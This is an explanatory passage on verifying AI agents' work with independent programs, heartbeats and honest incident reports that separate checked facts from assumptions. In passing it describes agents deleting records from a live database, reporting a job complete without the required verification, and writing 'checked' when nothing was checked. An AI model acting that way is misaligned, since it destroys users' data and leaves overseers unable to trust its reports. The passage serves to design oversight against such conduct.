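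A log can show that an agent opened a file but not that the agent understood the contents, and it would record a deletion from the wrong database as a success. A separate program therefore needs to check the outcome, for example by counting the records in the live database before and after the job. It should get the database's address from the company's own settings rather than from the agent, or it may repeat the agent's mistake. The program also needs to send a heartbeat, a regular signal that it is still running, and to have a way to reach the operator that doesn't depend on the agent.

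The same principle applies to procedures. In the *DecepEval* case, the rules required independent verification, but the agent could report the job complete without it. The system could instead keep the job's official status open until the verifying program confirmed that the old credentials no longer worked, even if the agent wrote that it had finished.

Some claims have no simple outcome to measure, such as "I found no other faults". For these, the report should state what the agent examined and what it is assuming. After a deletion like the one at Replit, a useful report might read:

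> As of 14:20, the live customer table is empty. It held 1,200 records at 14:05. I have confirmed that my delete command ran on this table at 14:12 (log entry 311). I am assuming that rollback does not cover this database, but I have not read its documentation or tried it. I don't know whether last night's backup is complete. I have stopped making changes. Could you please copy the current database, then test a rollback on the copy?

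If the agent had used the word "assumed", Lemkin would have known that he had good reason to try the rollback. A confidence figure might have helped less, since agents' stated confidence is often too high.

An agent can also write "checked" when it has checked nothing, so software should add that label only when it finds a log entry that supports the specific claim. It should mark every other claim as unconfirmed. For example, listing the backup files' names shows that a backup file exists, but confirming that the backup works would require a trial restore.

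Labelling every sentence would give the operator too much to read in an emergency. The report can start with the assumptions that would change the operator's next action, such as whether the data can be recovered, and leave the rest in the log.
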